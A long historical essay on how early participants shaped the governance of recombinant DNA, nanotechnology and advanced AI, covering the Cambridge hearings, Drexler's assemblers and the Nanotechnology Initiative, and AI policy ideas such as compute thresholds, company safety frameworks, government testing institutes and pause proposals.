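In early 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest containment level. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that Harvard advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists opposed the plan, and in June a Boston weekly reported the quarrel. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called a public hearing, which took place on the evening the NIH announced its guidelines. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!",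 according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and Krimsky. The board held public meetings twice a week that autumn and heard Harvard and MIT scientists explain their research. In its January 1977 report, the board said that scientists should not settle the risks and benefits among themselves, but it allowed most of the research to continue.

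The following month the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines binding in Cambridge, banned P4 research, and set up a city biohazards committee, with regular inspections of laboratories. The board had also recommended monitoring researchers' health. David Baltimore, the MIT biologist who had helped to organise Asilomar, complained that the city was forbidding work that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. The city's health commissioner was unsympathetic, and thought that biologists who lacked safe enough organisms for their experiments had a reason to create some.

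The hearings are evidence against the claim that Asilomar won public trust. The city acted sixteen months after the conference, and residents knew that scientists had been frightened enough to stop work. When a company wanted to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville in 1981, an alderman asked its scientists how residents should feel if scientists like them had been afraid five years earlier. Scientists may have earned some respect by admitting the danger, but they also told the public that there was something to fear.

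The Cambridge case fits the critics' argument about framing better, though not completely. The board treated the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its task and used the NIH's containment categories. Citizens had adopted much of the scientists' definition of the problem, but they rejected the idea that only scientists should apply it. Scheffler argues that they also changed the definition by treating the research as a public health matter for the surrounding city, and by raising questions about its sewers that had not come up at Asilomar.

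### The failed bills and the companies

Politicians still wanted a law after Asilomar. In March 1977 a federal committee recommended legislation to extend the NIH guidelines to everyone, including private companies, and Kennedy introduced the administration's bill in the Senate. Congress held hearings that year, including one on ethics and science policy recorded in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). No bill passed. Biologists lobbied hard against the proposals and had new evidence that the laboratory strains of *E. coli* were safer than people had feared. The guidelines probably helped them by giving Congress an alternative to a law. But the lobbying and the new evidence came two years after the conference, and the bills might well have passed without them.

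Cambridge and several other cities passed laws on recombinant DNA, although the National Library of Medicine says that no federal, state or local proposal became law. These local laws mattered because companies did not depend on NIH grants and so did not have to follow the NIH guidelines. Scheffler estimates that commercial work soon made up at least 95% of the use of recombinant DNA. The scientists' own rules therefore covered only a small part of that use, except where a city had written them into law.

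Some companies came to prefer cities that already had rules. In 1980 Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, was looking for a site near Harvard and MIT. One of its executives favoured Cambridge, despite its strict rules, because "the battle [...] has been fought" there, while nearby towns had not yet decided what to allow. Biogen also helped revive the Cambridge ordinance, which the city had accidentally repealed in 1978. The Genetics Institute tried to open in Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up when residents objected and officials considered a ban. It settled in Cambridge in 1982.

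The comparison between the two cities suggests that an early public debate can make later decisions easier. The comparison is imperfect because biotechnology firms also wanted to be near the universities, and some Californian firms chose towns with weaker rules. But by 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA, and industry groups had promoted Cambridge's rules as a model because investors and banks valued predictability.

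This pattern fits poorly with the idea that earlier debate brings more influence. The Asilomar participants had the most control over academic research, which was already under way. They had less over industrial use, which was several years off, and the least over engineered crops, which were about two decades off. The NIH's power to withhold grants from academic researchers mattered more than foresight.

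### Temporary rules and a lasting model

The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1979, and Grace found that by 2015 they placed few constraints on the research. Biologists had gained experience without any disaster and had learned that DNA often moves between species in nature. The Asilomar participants had expected to make corrections. Their statement called its risk categories "interim assignments" and recommended starting with stricter protection and adjusting it as knowledge improved. By Collingridge's standard this was a success, since people found fairly quickly that the rules were too strict and could easily relax them. The rules never had to be tightened, however, which would have been harder once laboratories and companies had invested in the work.

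Asilomar's influence as a model lasted much longer than its rules. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore called for a moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome, which a new editing method, CRISPR, had made much more feasible. The National Academies then organised an international summit for that December, citing Asilomar as a precedent. A 2017 meeting at the same site also borrowed the name for its Asilomar AI Principles.

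Jasanoff and colleagues warned before the summit that its organisers were copying "Asilomar-in-memory", a simplified story in which scientists identify the risks, restrain themselves for a while and then carry on. They thought scientists would again settle what counted as a risk before asking anyone else. They wanted repeated public discussion in which people could revise the original questions or decide not to use the technology at all. They also pointed out that insulin, the first great medical success of recombinant DNA, was still too expensive for some Americans decades later, a problem that containment levels do not address.

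The summit was less narrow than the critics had feared. Its closing statement said that it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until the safety questions were resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" about the use. Nobody at Asilomar had set a condition like the second. But the organisers did not say how to establish such a consensus, and at the next summit, in 2018, they called for a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials. This fits the critics' view that wider questions tend to give way to technical ones.

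On the eve of that second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had already used edited embryos to produce twin girls. In 1974 a letter from eleven Americans had been enough to stop everyone working in the field, but in 2018 far more people could do the work, and many of them had no obligations to the scientists calling for restraint.

The model probably survived because it suits scientists and is associated with a famous success, and because some of the organisers were still active. Lock-in is a less likely explanation, since nothing forced scientists to use the model again. *CRISPR as agent* identifies a feature of the original language worth keeping. The summary statement used "construct", "create" and related words nine times, with scientists doing the constructing, so readers could see who was responsible.

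### Fifty years later

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the conference's 50th anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* records that the organisers put biological weapons and the release of organisms outside containment on the agenda. Both subjects, missing in 1975, were now central. The organisers also invited many younger researchers, and one group issued a statement on mirror life.

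The historian Luis Campos, who led the planning, opened the meeting with three competing accounts of 1975, summarised in Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. In one, scientists governed themselves responsibly. In another, they damaged their own field by raising needless alarm. In the third, a small elite kept everyone else out. Each account has some support in the record. The feared organisms never appeared, which supports the second, but the participants could not have known in 1975 that this would be the case. The moratorium also delayed only some experiments, and for less than a year.

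Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the original conference as a performance in which scientists took responsibility by talking about it in front of witnesses. That may be why the number of journalists mattered. Twenty-one of them watched leading biologists vote to restrict their own work, and the resulting coverage reached people who would never read the NIH guidelines.

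The microbiologist Michael Imperiale doubts that anyone could do the same today. He told Michigan Public (2025) that in 1975 "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work, so it was possible to keep it more or less under control. The tools have since become cheap and widespread, and he no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide how the science moves forward.

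## Eric Drexler and molecular nanotechnology

In 1981 Eric Drexler, an engineer in his mid-twenties at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a paper proposing that people could design protein molecules to serve as machine parts. The first machines made this way would build better ones, and those would eventually build products to exact atomic specifications. He later called a machine that could do this an assembler and expected to see one within a few decades, but as of 2026 nobody has built one.

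Drexler took much of his evidence from biology. Living cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that follow genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins. If evolution could produce a programmable molecular machine, he reasoned, engineers could design others that worked with a wider range of materials. An assembler would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the product so that a bond formed only there. It could also make more assemblers. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler predicted that such machines would make almost anything cheaply and repair diseased bodies cell by cell. He followed it with a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992).

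Drexler called the field nanotechnology, after the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) credits the word to Norio Taniguchi, a Japanese researcher who used it in 1974 for very precise machining, but Drexler made it famous.

### Grey goo and the Foresight Institute

Machines that copy themselves could also multiply out of control. Drexler imagined a replicator that needs 1,000 seconds to make a copy. If the copies also replicated, their number would double every 1,000 seconds, and one machine would become about 69 billion after 36 doublings, or ten hours. By his reckoning they would weigh a ton within a day and more than the Earth within two, unless they ran out of raw material first. The idea that escaped replicators might consume all living things became known as grey goo. Drexler also warned that governments could use assemblers to produce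 weapons in enormous numbers or to spy on everybody.

Drexler wanted democracies to develop assemblers first, keep the early ones in sealed laboratories and build defences before anyone else had weapons. He did not ask for a ban, because he thought less careful countries would ignore it. In 1986 he and his wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare people for the technology. Its first conference, in 1989, attracted about 150 people, and more than half of the talks were about policy, social consequences, the theory of computation or assemblers.

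In 2000 Foresight published safety guidelines against building any replicator able to copy itself in a natural environment. Unlike the NIH after Asilomar, Foresight had no grants to withhold from people who ignored its rules, and there were no replicators to regulate.

### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

In June 1992 Senator Al Gore invited Drexler to testify at a hearing on technologies for a sustainable world. Drexler said that molecular control could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient, and Gore responded enthusiastically. *Will Small be Beautiful?* (McCray, 2005) calls this the most visible discussion of nanotechnology in Congress up to then.

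Meanwhile, chemists and physicists were learning to work at the same scale by other means. Researchers at IBM in Zurich had invented the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, and in 1990 two IBM researchers in California reported using one to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. In the mid-1990s Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, began planning a federal programme for this kind of research. According to McCray, he was determined to rid the field of its exaggerated claims. In March 1999 he asked the White House for about $500 million a year, more than four times what the government had spent on nanotechnology in 1997.

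President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 and proposed raising annual spending from $270 million to $495 million. Lane and Kalil, who had both promoted the plan inside the White House, write in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2005) that Congress provided $422 million. McCray gives $465 million. By either figure, annual spending rose by more than half in one year, and by 2005 it was over $1 billion.

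Officials defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres that have new properties because they are so small. This definition covered much existing work in chemistry and materials science. Projects could qualify without involving machines that build things, and one early product was stain-resistant trousers.

The promoters still used some of Drexler's language. In a brochure, the government promised to shape the world "atom by atom", and in 1998 Neal Lane told Congress about manufactured objects that might repair themselves. McCray traces that image directly to Drexler. The New Atlantis (2004) argues that politicians believed they were paying for Drexler's vision, and quotes a congressman who looked forward to "an age of self-replication".

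Governments would probably have paid for nanotechnology research without Drexler, perhaps under a different name. Lane and Kalil list the arguments they used for funding it, such as reviving the physical sciences, attracting students and keeping ahead of other countries, and none of these depends on assemblers. Senator Trent Lott liked the prospect of research money for states such as his own, Mississippi. Japan pledged $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991, the year before Drexler spoke to Gore's committee.

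### Bill Joy and Richard Smalley

In April 2000, while Congress was considering the budget, *Wired* magazine published an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would give small groups enormous destructive power. He took the idea of grey goo from Drexler but, unlike Drexler, called on scientists to give up the most dangerous research. McCray found no direct evidence that the essay influenced the debate in Congress. The essay did worry the Initiative's supporters, who had watched the public turn against genetically modified food.

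The most prominent scientific attack on assemblers came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. He had also testified in favour of the Initiative. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

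Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented the exchange that followed. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, so a machine based on them could make only the kinds of material that life makes, not steel or silicon. Drexler said his machines would need neither enzymes nor water, because they would bring reactive molecules together mechanically. Smalley thought pushing molecules together would not produce the intended reaction. He ended by accusing Drexler and his followers of having "scared our children".

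Drexler was right that he had not proposed the fingers Smalley criticized. But nobody had shown that the design he did defend could build anything, so Smalley had good reason to doubt it, and the two men could have learned more from experiments than from another exchange of letters.

### The study Congress changed

In 2003 Congress came close to ordering a review of the question. That April, Christine Peterson described the benefits of molecular manufacturing to the House Science Committee, and Langdon Winner called for panels of citizens to help direct the research. In May the House passed a nanotechnology bill by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The bill, as printed in the House Committee on Science's report *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), included a "Study on Molecular Manufacturing". That wording had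 changed by the time President Bush signed the final law, U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, on 3 December, two days after the date on the Drexler–Smalley exchange.

| Provision | House bill, May 2003 | Final Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| What the study had to provide | Barriers, relevant research and, if possible, a consensus on feasibility, with a timetable and research agenda if feasible | A finding on technical feasibility |
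| Safety of self-replicating machines | Included in a second study | Included in a second study |
| Distribution of molecular manufacturing development | Included in the second study | Left out |
| Effects on artificial intelligence | Included in the second study | Included in the second study |

In self-assembly, molecules move about at random, usually in a liquid, and settle into a stable structure because their shapes fit together, without a machine putting them in place. Manufacturers were already using the process to make membranes and medical sensors when Congress asked whether it was possible.

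Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea of a plot. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reports him saying that scientists and Congress had no interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions". But the Alliance's vice-president, Nathan Tinker, confirmed that it had complained about the study to Senator John McCain's staff. In Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004), he told a columnist that the government should concentrate on technologies likely to find a market within about 15 years, and doubted that a study costing perhaps $5 million would teach anyone much. Tinker had little reason to invent the lobbying, but his account does not prove that the lobbying caused the change.

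The change mattered less than either side seems to have expected, because the scientists who carried out the study considered the broader question anyway. Their report, the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), explains that simple self-assembly cannot make very complicated products because it has no way to correct mistakes. If each part goes wrong with probability p, the chance that all N parts come out right is (1 − p)^N. With one error in 1,000, a product of 1,000 parts would be perfect about 37% of the time, but a product of 10,000 parts only about once in 22,000 attempts. A practical factory would need something more elaborate, possibly including machines of the kind Drexler had described.

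The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that experiments had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. It said that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. So Drexler got a fairly respectful hearing despite the new wording. But in 2009 Adam Keiper reported in The New Atlantis that none of the federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments that the committee had wanted.

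### Why Drexler lost control of the field

Money was probably the main reason "nanotechnology" came to mean the work of chemists and materials scientists rather than Drexler's. They came later, but they had the funds to hire staff and build laboratories. Drexler had no comparable resources, and joked in 1998 that no agency had ever turned him down for a federal grant because "I haven't applied for any".

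Drexler also lacked scientific standing. His proposals were based on calculations rather than laboratory results, and both he and Foresight had close ties to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Szilárd had no job, which made it hard for him to persuade other physicists, but he could do the experiments they cared about. By the late 1990s well-known scientists were attending Foresight's conferences mainly to hear one another, and Smalley told MIT Technology Review that Drexler was "now almost a bystander".

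According to *Apostolic Succession* (Toumey, 2005), Drexler argued that specialists had relabelled their existing research to share in the excitement. He also argued that, after Joy's essay, the Initiative's leaders began to deny that molecular manufacturing was possible, because they feared the public would turn against them. In an open letter to the president, he complained that fashionable short-term topics had drawn resources away from molecular machines.

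Some scientists did want to distance themselves from Drexler. Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard told Toumey that he had avoided the word nanotechnology when naming his research group because of its association with Drexler, and adopted the word later because the public already used it. But the split predated Joy's essay. A critic had mocked Drexler's following as "nanoreligion" in 1991, and Roco was separating his programme from claims like Drexler's years before 2000. Fear may have made the Initiative's leaders more hostile to Drexler, but it does not explain why they first disagreed with him.

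Richard Jones, a British physicist, rejects the story that chemists hijacked a programme founded on Drexler's vision. In a comment on Keiper's article in The New Atlantis, he called it "hugely misleading at almost every point". He thinks it understates how original Drexler was in drawing on biology. He also thinks Drexler took the wrong lesson from biology, because molecular machines in water work on different principles from gears and factory arms. Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was American, and wrote that the quarrel was irrelevant in China, Korea and Japan.

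Research abroad is a serious problem for Drexler's account. An American lobby could persuade McCain's staff, but it could not stop every other government from funding work on assemblers. If scientists in those countries also found other projects more promising, the absence of a demonstrated route to an assembler explains the lack of funding better than American politics does. Keiper accepted much of Jones's history but disagreed with him about the Initiative.

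### Feynman as a founder after the fact

Both sides preferred to name a different founder, the physicist Richard Feynman. In his 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", Feynman imagined arranging atoms one by one and running a billion tiny factories. Clinton quoted him when he announced the Initiative, and Drexler described his own programme as the continuation of "the Feynman vision".

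Toumey tested whether the talk had started the field. He found only three citations of it in scientific journals in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. Annual citations did not reach ten until 1992, after the main inventions. He then wrote to four scientists who had helped invent the microscopes or first moved single atoms with them. All four said the talk had not influenced their work. One had read it years earlier but looked it up again only after he had moved his first atoms.

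Drexler had begun to develop his ideas before he came across Feynman's talk, but he cited it in the first sentence of his 1981 paper, and Toumey credits him with much of its rediscovery. The talk gave the new field an early starting date and linked it to a famous physicist. Feynman died in 1988, so he could not object to how people later used his name.

The citation counts don't measure influence on politicians, and Gore did know about the talk in 1992. Toumey also gives Drexler too much credit when he says that reading *Engines of Creation* eventually led to Smalley's Nobel Prize, but Smalley and his colleagues made the prize-winning discovery in 1985, a year before the book came out. Toumey's main finding is still convincing, and it means that later fame is poor evidence of early influence. Someone judging by Clinton's speech alone would have listed Feynman's talk among the most successful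 early interventions in any technology.

### What lasted

The word "nanotechnology" survived with a different meaning from Drexler's, but the public was still worried. Michael Crichton wrote a bestselling novel about swarms of tiny machines, and campaigners called for a moratorium on nanotechnology. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators, and that deliberate misuse was the greater danger. By then the idea of grey goo was so familiar that a technical paper had little chance of displacing it.

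The 2003 Act also paid for research on the social effects of nanotechnology, including a centre at Arizona State University. An article in The Conversation presents this work as having helped the technology to flourish, though one of its two authors, Andrew Maynard, had helped to lead the government's work on risks. Drexler's warnings were only one reason for the funding. Officials also remembered the protests against genetically modified crops, and the Human Genome Project had already set aside money for ethics.

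Regulators turned to the toxicity of nanoparticles, because very small particles can behave differently in the body from larger pieces of the same substance. Lane and Kalil report that by 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency was considering whether its chemical laws needed changing for such particles. Since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics companies to mark nano-sized ingredients on their labels. Drexler, whose main concern was machines that copy themselves, had little influence on these rules.

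His concerns did reach the Act and are still in it. The second study Congress ordered, on responsible development, was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence and artificial intelligence. The list was not meant to be complete, but it did not mention the toxicity of particles that companies were already putting in sunscreen.

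### Nordmann's objection and Roache's reply

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised this kind of priority in *If and Then* (2007). He argued that speculative ethics often moves from "if" to "then" without anyone noticing. A writer says that a technology would raise certain problems if it became possible, then treats those problems as demanding attention now, although nobody has shown that the technology is possible or likely. Nordmann also thought that ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to remote possibilities have less for what is already happening.

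Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that ethicists should direct their effort to wherever it protects or produces the most value, whether the problem is present or distant, rather than choose problems by how speculative they are. She argued that avoiding speculative cases would leave scientists without ethical guidance on research whose results are still uncertain, and would rule out some of the most important work in ethics. Seth Lazar has since defended anticipatory ethics for AI.

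The Act's list of topics supports Nordmann's worry about priorities. So does the Initiative's 2005 budget, less than 1% of which went to the agency's research on health and environmental effects. But it is hard to show that fear of grey goo caused this neglect, since agencies had their own reasons to prefer research that led to products. The fear may even have increased overall concern, by making officials more willing to fund studies of any risk.

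Roache seems right that a remote danger can deserve attention if it is serious enough. But her criterion requires some estimate of how likely the danger is and how much early work would reduce it. Toxicologists could already test the particles in sunscreen, but no replicator existed to study, and in 2006 the National Research Council could not predict what molecular factories would be able to do.

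## How early ideas about advanced AI reached law and company policy

Some people who followed Drexler's work in the 1990s also wrote about advanced AI, meaning computer systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Companies have since built systems that do much of what those writers described. Governments and companies have adopted rules for such systems, so the early proposals can be compared with what followed.

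### Three cohorts

The first cohort wrote before 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American, co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000, hoping to build a superhuman AI quickly. He then concluded that one with the wrong goals could kill everybody. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. His best-known book, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014, at the end of this period. Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, wrote his 2008 doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and co-founded the London company DeepMind two years later. All three wanted research on how to control a superhuman AI and asked for hardly any laws.

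Between 2014 and 2020, people who shared these worries built organisations. The Future of Life Institute started in 2014 and soon received $10 million from Elon Musk for safety research. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. At Oxford, Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the study of the Baruch Plan, led a group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Researchers in these circles were cautious about specific rules. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) mentioned that an international body might govern large-scale computing hardware, but took no position on the idea. They warned that locking in a badly designed body could be worse than having many overlapping ones.

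Ord had given similar advice in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years away, which left time to gather people, money and influence first.

The third cohort came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its members were no longer early participants in the strict sense, because millions of people were already using the technology. They can therefore be compared with the early participants as a group of latecomers, which the other cases mostly lack. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) was probably the cohort's most influential paper. Eight of its 24 authors listed an AI company among their employers or affiliations, and several had come through the Oxford group.

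In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that governments learn to measure and monitor AI systems themselves.

| Idea | Early statements | Main adopters | Another plausible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that apply above a set amount of training compute | Yudkowsky, March 2023; Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | US executive order, October 2023 (10^26 operations); EU AI Act, 2024 (10^25); California's SB 53, September 2025 (10^26) | Export controls on fast computers |
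| Company safety frameworks with capability thresholds | ARC Evals, a testing group, September 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023; OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biosafety levels in laboratories |
| Outside testing and government institutes | Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | Britain and the United States, November 2023 | Drug regulation and older government testing of software |
| Slowing or pausing development | Bostrom, 2002; Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Anthropic, as a conditional pledge, September 2023 | Bill Joy's essay of 2000; the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA |

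Of the four ideas, only the last goes back to the first cohort in a form similar to today's. The other three became specific enough to use between 2021 and 2023, and governments or companies adopted each within about two years.

### Compute thresholds

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. People measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. For a language model with N parameters (adjustable numbers) that trains on D tokens (words or parts of words), a common estimate is:

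compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, which is nine times the European threshold and just under the American one.

Anderljung and colleagues favored measuring the computation used to train a model because a developer can work it out before training starts and only rich companies can afford to reach a high figure. They suggested 10^26 operations as an example threshold, and estimated that this would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone. Less than four months later, President Biden signed an executive order using the same figure. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), companies above the threshold had to notify the government before development,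 report how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The EU set a lower threshold and required more, including risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

The matching figure of 10^26 operations could have been chosen independently. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so anyone who wanted a round number that no existing model had reached would probably have picked 10^26 as well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), however, describes 10^26 as an emerging standard and credits the approach partly to the 2023 paper.

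The general idea also had other sources. American officials had restricted exports of computers by their speed since the Cold War, and in October 2022 they did the same for AI chips. One of the 24 authors, Kevin Wolf, had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that influential Chinese scholars have also advocated compute thresholds.

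Governments adopted the compute threshold without the proposed method for updating it. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a threshold that would fall by formula as developers learned to do more with less compute, much as some American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Yudkowsky had also wanted his ceiling to fall over time. The American and European rules instead set fixed figures, which officials could revise.

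If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, about the rate that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a result that once took 10^26 operations will take about 4.4 × 10^24 after three years, less than half the European threshold. The largest companies also keep spending more, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore both miss dangerous models and burden ordinary ones.

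Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors, became the best-known critic. The paper had cautioned that not all its authors endorsed every claim. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objected that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Small models were also improving fast. Aya 23, from her own laboratory, easily outperformed BLOOM, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. No model then in public use met the American criterion, so the order did nothing about the risks of existing models. She wanted a threshold that moved with each year's models and an index that combined compute with other measures.

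Developers can also make a model more capable after training. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that a developer could keep a model below the threshold and then let it use far more compute each time it answers a question. He thought the gain would level off without further research, but still considered this a big challenge to the whole approach. The governance team at MIRI, Yudkowsky's old institute, is less worried about the problem Ord raised. Its *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* presents data in which models with more training compute still do better at any given amount of compute per answer.

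Supporters mostly defend compute thresholds as a first filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish thresholds set above, at and below the level of the most advanced models, and note that a threshold meant to track those models has to move with them. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds give companies one more reason to use less compute and so escape scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that without a threshold, start-ups would have to test models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. This seems right, but it is a better argument for the moving threshold proposed in 2023 than for the fixed ones governments adopted.

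### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written promise to watch for certain dangerous abilities in its models, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and to add protections if they appear. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, after working with ARC Evals. Anthropic said it had loosely modelled the framework's AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Both follow the principle from Asilomar that containment should match the estimated risk. The framework's structure therefore came from biology, although early writers on AI supplied many of the dangers it covers.

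Specialists already widely supported the idea that AI laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In a survey cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 93% of 51 experts agreed with it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

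The first three companies to publish a safety framework were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which had founders from the first two cohorts or staff who had worked with them. Meta, which had no such founders and whose chief AI scientist dismissed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, published one only in February 2025, after it had signed the Seoul promise. This is fairly good evidence that early participants mattered, because a company that cared only about its reputation could have promised many other things, and the first companies to choose this promise were those with the strongest ties to the early debate.

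### Outside testing and government institutes

In the spring of 2023 Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both were to test companies' models for dangerous abilities, but companies could decline to take part.

The people involved had moved between the laboratories, universities and government. Jade Leung helped to run the Oxford governance group, was a main author of the 2023 paper while working at OpenAI, and then became the British institute's chief technology officer. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon judged that by October 2023 researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated British efforts to regulate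 advanced AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often gives priority to risks of extinction.

Some government would probably have begun testing chatbots even without Whittlestone and Clark, because governments already tested drugs and aircraft, and NIST had been testing companies' face-recognition software since 2000. The early network's contribution is easier to see in what the institutes chose to test for and in how quickly Britain found people who could do the testing.

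### Proposals to slow down or pause

In 2002 Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The idea had little effect until March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk, who had incorporated a new AI company earlier that month, but no major laboratory stopped training such systems.

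A week later Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that six months was far too little. He called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. Critics claimed he had proposed nuclear strikes, which he denied, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*.

Anderljung and colleagues suggested a milder version, in which safety standards might limit each new model to some multiple of the compute used for the largest model already known to be safe. No government adopted this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) later proposed using compute limits as a global "pause button", with about 10^25 operations as a possible first ceiling. That proposal has not been adopted either.

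The early network may have held the idea back as well as spread it. A comment on an effective altruism forum, under the heading *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA*, relays campaigner Holly Elmore's complaint that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence with the AI companies. This is one campaigner's account, but it fits the record, since the ideas that spread fastest were those the companies could accept.

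### Money and staff

Most of what the public knows about the network comes from Politico's investigations in late 2023. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The foundation had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, and $30 million to OpenAI.

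The sums in the article, including smaller grants to Horizon and the Center for AI Safety, total about $150 million since 2017. By then, Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The foundation's money probably achieved more because it arrived early, when few other donors were funding AI policy work.

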